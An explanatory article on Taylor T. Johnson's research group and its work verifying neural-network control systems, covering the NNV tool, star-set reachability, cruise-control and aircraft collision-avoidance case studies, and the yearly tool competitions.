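# Taylor T. Johnson on verifying the safety of systems controlled by neural networks

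## What closed-loop verification asks and how Johnson's group computes it

Taylor T. Johnson is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Johnson's 2013 doctorate from the University of Illinois was on hybrid automata, which model systems that mix software and physics as continuous motion interrupted by discrete program steps. Johnson joined Vanderbilt in 2016, and by the end of 2017 the group there was publishing verification methods for neural networks. Much of its work since then concerns vehicles and machines that take their braking, steering or thrust commands from a neural network. The group's main software is the Neural Network Verification tool (NNV), an open-source MATLAB program that Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe in *NNV*.

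A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit some data or earn a high reward. Nobody writes its behaviour as rules, so an engineer cannot tell from the weights whether a network controlling a car will brake in time. Even a well-trained network can produce a badly wrong output when its input changes slightly.

### The closed-loop problem

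A neural network control system consists of a physical system, called the plant, and a neural network that controls it. The plant might be a car, for example. Its equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state (such as position and speed), ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the control input (such as acceleration). The network takes the state as input and outputs u, the plant moves, and the cycle repeats with the new state.

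Computing an output takes time, so the network acts only at regular sampling instants t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and u keeps its value in between. The gap between two instants is the control period, a tenth of a second in the group's cruise-control studies. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, write the whole loop as

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), Φ(y(tₖ), v(tₖ))) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

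where Φ is the network, y the measured part of the state and v any outside reference, such as the speed a driver has chosen.

To pose a safety question, an engineer adds a starting set X₀, a set S of acceptable states and a time horizon. The starting set might contain every combination of a distance between 97 and 97.5 metres and a speed between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. The reachable set R(t) is the set of states the system can be in at time t after starting anywhere in X₀. The system is safe if and only if R(t) stays within S over the whole horizon.

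The obvious way to look for a safety violation is to simulate the model from one starting state to the horizon and check whether it breaks the requirement. Researchers call the search for a bad run falsification. One bad run proves the model unsafe, but even a thousand good runs cannot prove it safe, because a starting set like the one above holds infinitely many states. If one start in a thousand leads to a crash, a thousand random runs would still miss all of the bad starts about 37 per cent of the time. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, although it cannot give a formal guarantee. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, likewise describe falsification as a good way to find bugs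 that offers weaker assurance than a proof.

Open-loop verification proves a property of a network's outputs for every input in a given set, even an infinite one, with no plant attached. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) explain that this is not enough because the requirement usually concerns the plant's state, which depends on the physical dynamics as well as on the network.

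The same open-loop proof about a network can hold whether the closed-loop system is safe or unsafe. For example, suppose the controller is u = −ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is the function that most of the networks in this field apply at each neuron. An open-loop check over all x from 1 to 3 proves that u lies between −3 and −1, so the controller always pushes the state down, with a magnitude of at most 3. The safety requirement is x ≥ 0. If the plant is x⁺ = x + 0.5u, where x⁺ is the state one control period later, each state halves at every step and stays positive. If the plant is x⁺ = x + 1.5u, which responds three times as strongly, a start at x = 1 leads to −0.5 after one period and violates the requirement.

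A closed loop also makes it hard to know which inputs to check. An open-loop proof starts from a fixed set of inputs, but in a closed loop, the inputs a controller receives in its tenth period depend on its outputs in the previous nine.

For most systems, no algorithm can compute R(t) exactly, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R(t) and possibly more. If this larger set stays inside S, so does R(t), and the proof is complete. If it contains forbidden states, the system may still be safe, because those states may all lie outside R(t). Most of the technical effort goes into keeping the over-approximation close to R(t). This is hard in a closed loop because the extra states from one control period become part of the starting set for the next.

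### Star sets and the algorithm

The group's answer since 2019 rests on a particular way of writing down a set. A star set consists of all points

x = c + Σ αᵢvᵢ with Pα ≤ q

where c is a centre, v₁ to vₘ are direction vectors, and α₁ to αₘ are weights. The matrix P and the vector q hold linear constraints on those weights. The interval [1, 3], for example, is the star with centre 2, the single direction 1 and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, show that every bounded convex polyhedron (a flat-sided solid without dents, in any number of dimensions) is a star. The definition has lasted: Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, build the tool's newest version on it.

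In each control period, the program starts with a star of possible plant states and passes it through the network layer by layer. Each layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Doing this to a star gives another star, with centre Wc + b and directions Wvᵢ, and leaves the constraints on the star's weights unchanged. This takes a few matrix multiplications. The group's previous method was slow because it stored polyhedra directly and had to keep converting between a list of faces and a list of corners.

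The program then applies the ReLU one neuron at a time. It first finds the lowest and highest values that the neuron's input xᵢ can take over the star. Each bound comes from solving a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Fast solvers exist for such problems. If xᵢ is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing, and if xᵢ is never positive, the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero everywhere.

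When the range of xᵢ includes both negative and positive values, the exact method splits the star along xᵢ = 0 by adding one constraint to each copy. The half with xᵢ ≥ 0 is unchanged, and in the other half coordinate i becomes zero. Both results are stars. Each split can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce 2ᴺ of them in the worst case. Real counts are far lower. Tran and colleagues report 421 stars for one property of a 300-neuron aircraft network.

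The approximate method avoids the cut. Write y for the neuron's output, and l and h for the lower and upper bounds on its input, with l < 0 < h. The method adds one new weight to the star, standing for y, and three linear constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ xᵢ
- y ≤ h(xᵢ − l)/(h − l)

On a graph of output against input, these three constraints enclose a triangle, two sides of which form the bent line of the true ReLU. Each input star produces a single output star, which includes some points that the real network never produces. The star grows modestly, by at most N weights and 3N constraints over the whole network. Competing methods of the time enclosed the same line in looser shapes. One used a parallelogram, and another used a triangle with only two of the three constraints, to save computation.

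After the last layer the program has a set of possible controls, and the plant has to move. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, exploit the fact that the control stars still use the weights of the state star they came from. Collect the directions of the state star into a matrix V. A choice of α then picks out a state c + Vα, and the same α picks out the control c̃ + Ṽα that the network puts out in exactly that state. The next state is therefore

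x⁺ = (Ac + Bc̃) + (AV + BṼ)α

under the constraints of the control star. This is a star once more, and it pairs no state with a control that belongs to a different one.

The program then checks safety. If linear inequalities describe the forbidden region, the program adds them to the star's constraints and uses a linear-program solver to check whether any α satisfies all the constraints. If none does, no reachable state is forbidden at that step. The new star becomes the starting set for the next control period, and the cycle repeats up to the horizon.

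### A worked example

Take the toy controller again, with the gentler plant: u = −ReLU(x), x⁺ = x + 0.5u, start x in [1, 3], requirement x ≥ 0. The starting star is x = 2 + α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Its values are all positive, so the ReLU leaves it alone and the control is u = −2 − α. The plant step gives

x⁺ = (2 + α) + 0.5(−2 − α) = 1 + 0.5α

which is the interval [0.5, 1.5]. Another round gives 0.5 + 0.25α, or [0.25, 0.75]. The set shrinks towards zero without crossing it, and the proof goes through for as many steps as anyone cares to compute.

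If the analysis drops the link between x and u and keeps only their ranges, it has to allow every pairing of a state in [1, 3] with a control in [−3, −1]. These include x = 1 with u = −3, a control that the network gives only at x = 3. That pairing yields −0.5, so the proof fails at the first step.

| Control periods elapsed | Star set | x and u as independent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
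| 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.75] | [−1.75, 2.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.375] | [−3, 2.5] |

The true set halves in width at every step, while the intervals in the second column keep growing. Those intervals are correct, since each one contains the true set, but they are useless for the proof.

Starting from the interval [−1, 1] shows how the ReLU splits a star. This example ignores the requirement x ≥ 0, since half of these starts already violate it. The star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and it is split at zero because its range includes both signs. Where α ≥ 0, the control is −α and the next state is 0.5α, which covers [0, 0.5]. Where α < 0, the control is zero and the state doesn't change, so it remains between −1 and 0. The two resulting stars together cover [−1, 0.5]. Neither has zero in its interior, so the next period needs no further split.

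With the approximate method, y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ α and y ≤ (α + 1)/2, and the next state is α − 0.5y. Its range is also [−1, 0.5]. At x = 0, the constraints allow any y from 0 to 0.5, although the real controller gives 0. The false next states this creates don't widen the range here, because other starting states reach them anyway. Treating α and y as independent intervals would have given [−1.5, 1].

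In the group's simulation-guided method, Xiang and colleagues used sample runs to decide where to cut a network's input range into finer boxes. On a robot-arm network, this took 397 boxes, while a uniform grid needed 16,384. But as in other interval methods, the boxes don't record how the control depends on the state, whereas star sets do.

### How the error grows over a horizon

The same effect determines whether a realistic proof succeeds. In the emergency braking system that Tran and colleagues studied in 2019, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a network trained by trial and error in a driving simulator chooses the braking force. The plant has two state variables, distance and speed, and a control period of a fifteenth of a second. Because the plant model expects an acceleration, a second network with 80 neurons converts braking force into acceleration, and it also needs the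 car's speed as an input. Interval and polyhedron methods cannot keep track of which braking force goes with which speed, and the sets they computed became too large to use after two control periods.

The exact star method has no such error, but it can produce many stars, which slows the analysis. Five periods took 12 seconds to analyse and fifty took 831. Johnson's group therefore also uses a faster method that computes the network's output exactly, then replaces all the stars with the smallest box around them at the end of each period. The triangle approximation above, by contrast, is applied inside the network. Boxing preserves the link between state and control within each period and loses only the relation between distance and speed from one period to the next. With it, fifty periods took 104 seconds, and the error against the exact sets was almost zero for the first 45 periods and very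 small for the last five. That is a strong result for a plant with two variables, but boxing might add more error on a plant whose variables depend on each other more tightly.

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), before it used star sets, Johnson's group alternated between analysing the network and the plant, an approach other researchers still use. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also alternates between them, holding the control constant over each period and using a different kind of set. The alternative is to chain together copies of the loop, one for each period, and analyse the chain in a single pass. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off between computation and tightness.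 Akinwande and colleagues see the same trade-off across the field, where the most precise methods scale poorly and even forward analysis remains difficult when the plant is nonlinear.

### Which systems get exact answers

NNV gives exact answers only when the plant is a linear discrete-time model and the network uses ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function. Even then, the proof covers only the sampling instants, because a discrete-time model has no states between them.

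A car model is nonlinear if it includes drag that grows with the square of speed. For nonlinear plants, Tran and colleagues compute the plant step with CORA, a reachability tool by Matthias Althoff. CORA divides the control period into shorter steps, approximates the equations of motion by linear ones in each, and enlarges the resulting set to allow for the approximation error. It works with zonotopes, which are stars whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, so the last zonotope in each period can be used directly in the network's star analysis. The sets now cover continuous time, but each short step can add states the system cannot reach, and the result is always an over-approximation. The result is also an over-approximation for any plant if the network uses smoothly curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

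### Safe, unsafe and unknown

With an exact analysis, NNV returns either "safe" or "unsafe", and gives a complete set of counterexamples when the verdict is unsafe. It can do this because each star at a later step still uses the weights of the starting star. The constraints that describe the star's forbidden part, combined with the original centre and directions, therefore also describe every starting state that leads there.

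An over-approximate analysis can prove that a system is safe but cannot by itself prove that it is unsafe. If the computed set touches the forbidden region, NNV attempts falsification by simulating runs from random starts, 1,000 of them in its cruise-control experiment. The verdict is "unsafe" if a run breaks the requirement and "unknown" otherwise. For the toy system, the interval analysis would lead to "unknown", because its set reaches −0.5 but the system never reaches a negative state that a simulation could find.

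The braking study shows how engineers can use the verdicts. It required the time to collision to stay longer, at every step, than the time needed to stop the car under full braking. The researchers gradually raised the initial speed until the analysis could no longer prove this over 50 control periods. The proof succeeded at speeds up to 26 metres per second for obstacles 90 to 100 metres away, but only up to 4 metres per second for obstacles 10 to 20 metres away. Above those speeds the verdict was "uncertain", which may mean that the controller is bad or only that the computed set of possible states is too loose.

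The proof also covers only a limited time. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, the authors proved the requirement for 60 control periods, or four seconds, which was twice the minimum they had set. But in a simulated run from nearly the same start, the car took about eight and a half seconds to stop.

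## Adaptive cruise control and the yearly comparison of tools

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed a driver has chosen until a slower car appears ahead, then adjusts the speed to keep a safe distance. Johnson's group has used it as a test case since 2019. In their 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues checked one network with two slightly different models of the same cars and found the system safe under one model and unsafe under the other.

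### The 2020 experiment

The network has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the chosen speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. Each of the two cars has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, which follow

ẋ = v, v̇ = γ, γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv²

where a is the commanded acceleration. The true acceleration approaches the command with a lag of about half a second. The last term stands for friction, with μ = 0.0001. The first plant model leaves friction out (μ = 0) and moves in discrete steps of 0.1 seconds, which makes it linear. The second keeps the friction term and runs in continuous time.

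At the start, the driver of the lead car brakes hard, with a = −5 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, or 50 control periods, the gap must satisfy

x_lead − x_own ≥ 10 + 1.4 × v_own

The lead car starts between 90 and 92 metres along the road. The following car starts between 30 and 31 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second. The initial gap is therefore 59 to 62 metres, which is 6.3 to 10 metres more than the required 52 to 52.7 metres. If both cars start at 30 metres per second and 60 metres apart, and the following car holds its speed, the gap drops below the required 52 metres after about 2.2 seconds and is about 9 metres after five seconds. The network has to brake early to pass the test, and it fails if the car follows too closely, even if the cars don't crash.

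Tran and colleagues split the lead car's starting speed into six ranges and analysed each with star sets, enclosing the result in a box after every control period.

| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Linear model | Time (s) | Model with friction | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe | 9.6 | unsafe | 346.6 |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.5 | unsafe | 277.5 |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.8 | unsafe | 289.7 |
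| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.8 | unsafe | 315.6 |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.2 | unsafe | 305.6 |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.1 | unsafe | 372.0 |

On the linear model, the controller is safe if the lead car starts at 27 metres per second or more. Below that speed, the gap closes sooner and the controller fails to keep a safe distance. When the model includes friction, the controller fails in all six ranges.

The three "safe" verdicts are proofs that cover every starting state in the set. Each "unsafe" verdict is based on a simulated run that broke the requirement, so in the model with friction the controller lets the car follow too closely from some starting states.

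### What the reversal means

Tran and colleagues call the result surprising. They explain that the network was trained on the linear model and does worse on any other. They add that a simulation never matches the real system exactly, so a controller trained in simulation may not work in practice.

The linear proof is still correct, but it covers only one set of equations and does not show how far they can change before the result becomes false. An engineer who had run only the linear analysis would have had a valid proof for lead speeds of 27 to 30 metres per second, and no warning that the result would no longer hold after a small correction to the model.

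The friction term is so small that the reversal is hard to explain. The linear proof holds for lead speeds down to 27 metres per second, while the model with friction fails even at 29 to 30. At 30 metres per second, friction lowers a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 metres per second squared. Its direct effect also seems to work in the wrong direction, because it slows the faster car more. As long as the following car is the faster one, friction would slightly widen the gap if the commands stayed the same, by less than half a metre over five seconds. The network may respond very differently to slightly different readings, or another difference between the models may matter. The linear model is discrete and the one with friction is continuous, and the experiment did not include a continuous model without friction, which could have separated the two changes. The result is therefore good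 evidence that a proof may not carry over to a similar model, but weaker evidence that friction is the cause.

One partial remedy is to put the uncertainty into the model, for example by letting μ take any value in a range and proving safety for all of them. One of the competition benchmarks described below, a simple car that steers towards a target, has an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its equations, and a proof must hold for every possible value. Adding uncertainty makes the computed sets larger and the proof harder, and it helps only with errors that the engineer thought to include.

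### Cruise control in the yearly competition

In 2019, Johnson co-founded AINNCS (Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems), a yearly comparison of closed-loop verification tools. It is a category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a research workshop. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) describes the first edition, in which three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) tackled five benchmarks. On average, each tool verified fewer than two of them, according to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). By 2024, the comparison had five tools and 12 benchmarks.

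The organisers do not rank the tools. Since 2023 they have run them all on the same server, which makes the times easier to compare, though the tools are written in programming languages that differ in speed. Many of the tools need their developers to tune settings by hand for each benchmark. The results therefore show what a tool can do when experts run it, and a new user with a new problem might get worse results.

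In the 2026 edition, all four participating tools proved the cruise control safe (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.49 and immrax 0.12. The model uses the same friction coefficient as in 2020, and the network again has five layers of 20 neurons.

This does not contradict the 2020 result, because the competition uses a much milder scenario. That scenario comes from *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019).

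| | 2020 experiment | AINNCS |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's braking command (m/s²) | −5 | −2 |
| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | 24–30 | 32–32.2 |
| Own starting speed (m/s) | 30–30.5 | 30–30.2 |
| Initial gap (m) | 59–62 | 79–100 |
| Required gap at the start (m) | 52–52.7 | 52–52.3 |

In the AINNCS scenario, the lead car starts out faster than the car behind it and brakes gently, and the initial gap is at least 26 metres more than required. The equations imply that a following car with no controller, holding a constant speed, would pass the benchmark, with a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds in the worst case. The network can fail only by making the car speed up when it shouldn't. The benchmark is still useful for comparing tools, but a proof of safety here is little evidence that the network brakes well.

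The time for immrax is also not comparable with the others. The other three tools analyse a network that acts every 0.1 seconds, while the version of immrax in the competition can only handle a network that updates its command continuously. This difference can change the result. On a benchmark where a network must swing a pendulum towards the upright position within half a second, the other three tools proved that the controller succeeds, but the immrax team found a run in which it fails with continuous feedback.

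### What remains hard

The 12 benchmarks make 23 cases, because some come with several controllers or starting conditions. CROWN-Reach gave a definite verdict on 21 cases and CORA on 20. But the systems are small. Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Tools for open-loop verification can handle much larger networks. The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

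Three benchmarks show different sources of difficulty. The first is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose model has 12 state variables. The drone starts within 0.4 metres of the origin in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 metres per second along each axis. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. Cutting helps because a smaller set produces less approximation error, but the number of pieces multiplies with every variable that is cut. JuliaReach could not complete the proof, although its simulations suggested that the controller works. It succeeded only when its developers made the starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

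CartPole has only four state variables. A cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, and between the eighth and tenth second the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 control periods, ten times as many as in cruise control. Error accumulates over these periods, but the computed set must still fit within the target at the end. CORA completed the proof in 227 seconds, but only after its developers shrank each variable's starting range to 40 per cent of its original width, leaving about 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

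In 2024, GoTube was the only tool to verify CartPole. It uses a statistical method whose conclusions hold with a chosen level of confidence, 90 per cent in the competition. The method avoids accumulating error from one step to the next, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that comparing GoTube with tools that give full proofs may be unfair.

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds. The plant is linear and has four state variables, and the network acts only once a second. No tool in 2026 could prove the requirement for the full starting set. The requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer:

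speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Speed and distance both involve square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the safe region is curved, whereas the other benchmarks have flat-sided ones. Sasaki and colleagues blame the benchmark's difficulty on this. The starting set probably makes it worse. At its nearest corner, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest allowed start is 0.396. A computed set that is even slightly too large will cross the limit almost at once. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of starting velocities, the tool finished the proof in about 7 seconds.

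How a network was trained also affects how easily a tool can verify it. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark has two neural network controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

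### NNV in the competition and since

NNV was not among the four tools compared in 2026, although that year's report lists Sasaki, Wooding and Johnson, all from Vanderbilt, as its first three authors. NNV took part in 2024 and 2025 and reached a definite verdict on 15 of the 23 cases each year. It verified cruise control in 25.0 seconds in 2024 and 26.8 seconds in 2025, compared with 305 seconds for the same scenario on a desktop computer in 2019. JuliaReach took 0.64 seconds in 2025.

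According to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), NNV could not settle several cases in 2025, including the quadrotor, CartPole and docking, because the sets it computed were too large. For the same reason, NNV had to cut the starting set of the pendulum benchmark into 1,400 regions and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 regions and 11 seconds.

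Most of NNV's recent development has been outside closed-loop verification. According to Tumlin and colleagues, NNV 2.0, from 2023, extended the tool to recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural differential equations, in which a network defines a rate of change. The only new kind of plant it added was the hybrid automaton, which can switch between different equations of motion.

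NNV3, from 2026, can verify networks that process video, three-dimensional medical scans or graphs such as power grids, and it can check whether a decision changes with a person's sensitive attributes. It also has a sampling mode that gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks too large for a full proof. This version added no new kind of plant.

Another addition handles small errors in a network's weights, such as those from rounding to save memory. In one test, the researchers let the weights of a single layer vary by 0.2 per cent of their range. NNV3 proved that the network's classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images of handwritten digits, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The network did not control a system in this test, but rounding could also matter for controllers, because a closed-loop proof normally assumes exact weights.

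### CLIPPER, a rival approach

NNV moves a set of states forward one control period at a time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that can instead chain the periods together and analyse them in one pass. CLIPPER encloses every nonlinear part of the chain between two linear functions and combines these functions to get upper and lower bounds on the later states.

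If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, CLIPPER uses branch and bound, which splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each part. It can split the range of a state variable at any period, or separate the case where a neuron's input is positive from the case where it is negative. It chooses the split that it estimates would tighten the bounds most. The proof is complete when every branch satisfies the requirement, and a single counterexample ends the search. The branches can run in parallel on a graphics processor.

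Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other tools, not including NNV, on 12 cases from the 2025 AINNCS benchmarks. The table gives times in seconds for six of the cases, and a dash means the tool reached no conclusion.

| Case | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
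| Simple car steering to a target | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Navigation, first controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 cases, CORA 8 and immrax 7. In 4 of CLIPPER's 10, the requirement does not hold, and "solved" means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER was usually the fastest, but CORA was faster on the steering and navigation cases. CORA also computed the smallest final set more often. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER reports each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When a car turns, its set of possible states rotates, and such a box around a tilted set contains a lot of empty space.

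These times cannot be compared with those from the competition. In the competition, CORA verified the quadrotor and CROWN-Reach verified cruise control, but neither tool verified the same benchmark here. Akinwande and colleagues used discrete-time versions of the benchmarks, which replace the continuous motion within each period with one straight step, x + f(x, u)Δt. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach and immrax to handle these versions.

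The switch to discrete time also changed which requirements hold. In the discrete versions, sample runs indicated failures by the pendulum controller and by two controllers that steady a cart on a spring by rotating a weight. In the 2026 competition, at least three tools had proved that each of these controllers meets its requirement in continuous time.

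## Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is under development to replace the system that airliners use today. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. It gives the remote pilot one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second.

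The advisories come from a table that engineers compute in advance. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It holds a score for each of the five advisories at 120 million combinations of these inputs, or 600 million scores in total. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, report that the original tables need hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where neighbouring values barely differ reduces this to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware.

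Researchers outside Johnson's group therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in about 5 megabytes. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. It takes the other five inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Because the networks only approximate the table, evidence that the table is safe does not automatically apply to them.

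### What the open-loop checks established

The paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verification tool, defined ten open-loop properties for these networks, and the properties became a standard test for the field. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at close to the speed of sound.

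In 2020, Tran and colleagues checked property 3 on all 45 networks and found that 42 satisfy it and 3 do not. The key to the paper's results table swaps "safe" and "unsafe", but the text makes clear which networks count as proved.

| Method | Networks proved to satisfy property 3 | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 |
| NNV, exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 |
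| NNV, approximate star sets | 29 | 52 |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 |

The exact star method was about 21 times as fast as Reluplex but slower than ReluVal, a tool based on intervals. Of the methods that proved the property for most of the networks, the approximate method was the fastest, but it failed to prove it for 13 networks that satisfy it. The 3 networks that violate the property are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. The original property excludes these networks, presumably because there is no need to turn when the other aircraft is at a different height.

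These checks are now routine. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for open-loop tools, still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark, alongside far larger image networks. In 2026, NNV came fifth of 13 tools and α,β-CROWN came first, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Why they do not settle whether aircraft collide

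A network can satisfy property 3 and still let two aircraft collide. At the speeds in the property, the aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, so if the two are at the same height, a near mid-air collision is already unavoidable. The property also rules out only one of the five advisories. A network would still satisfy it by advising a turn towards the intruder, or by switching between left and right at every step, which would keep the aircraft flying almost straight ahead.

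A whole sequence of advisories, starting early enough, must keep the aircraft apart. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call this property much more important than the open-loop ones. It is also harder to prove, because each advisory determines which network runs next. If a set of possible states leads to more than one advisory, the analysis has to follow each advisory with a different network.

### Ten encounters

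The 2021 paper, which Johnson's group presented at an aerospace conference, proposed ten closed-loop encounters. Its co-authors include Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Both aircraft fly at the same height and at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. This needs only 5 of the 45 networks, the ones for no vertical separation. Each aircraft follows

ẋ = v cos ψ, ẏ = v sin ψ, ψ̇ = u

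where v is its speed, ψ its heading and u its turn rate. The networks issue an advisory every two seconds.

| Encounter | Intruder's bearing | Distance (ft) | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| Intruder tail chase | behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
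| Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
| Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| Own tail chase | ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| Head-on | ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

In eight of the ten encounters, the aircraft would collide after 100 seconds if neither turned. In "left closing", they would collide after a little over seven minutes. At the speeds printed for "right gaining", they would miss each other by about 4,500 feet from the nominal start if neither turned. Only one encounter is head-on, because air traffic rules normally keep aircraft flying in opposite directions at least 1,000 feet apart in height.

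The researchers analysed the encounters with NNV and with nnenum, a tool by Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University that also uses star sets. With nnenum, the aircraft could start anywhere in a box extending 5,000 feet to either side of the nominal position and 200 feet ahead of and behind it. NNV could handle only a box extending 100 feet in each direction, a hundredth of the area. For NNV, the researchers also used simulations to start the analysis shortly before the first turn, so its proofs don't cover uncertainty about the earlier part of the flight. In the intruder tail chase, NNV ran out of memory because its sets kept splitting, and the researchers had to drop the uncertainty along the direction of flight. Within these limits, both tools found all ten encounters safe.

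### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues gave both tools the large starting box in a longer study, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They also explained how NNV uses a feature they introduced in 2021 to limit the number of sets it has to analyse. If the program records only the possible advisories and the possible sets of states, it has to combine every advisory with every set. In the paper's example, with two possible advisories for each set, this produces 781,250 sets after ten steps. Recording which advisory belongs to which set reduces the number to 512.

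Both tools again found all ten encounters safe, and the aircraft stayed much farther apart than 500 feet. An earlier interval-based method by another group could verify only 75 per cent of the starting area in the seven encounters where the intruder comes from the side. When an intruder approaches from one side, the networks turn the aircraft towards the opposite side. In the head-on encounter, they advise a weak right turn after about 50 seconds, when the aircraft are still some 60,000 feet apart.

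On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. NNV therefore took about 800 times as long, although the paper's conclusion describes the difference as four orders of magnitude. NNV was slower partly because it has to divide the starting set in advance, while nnenum splits sets only when it needs to.

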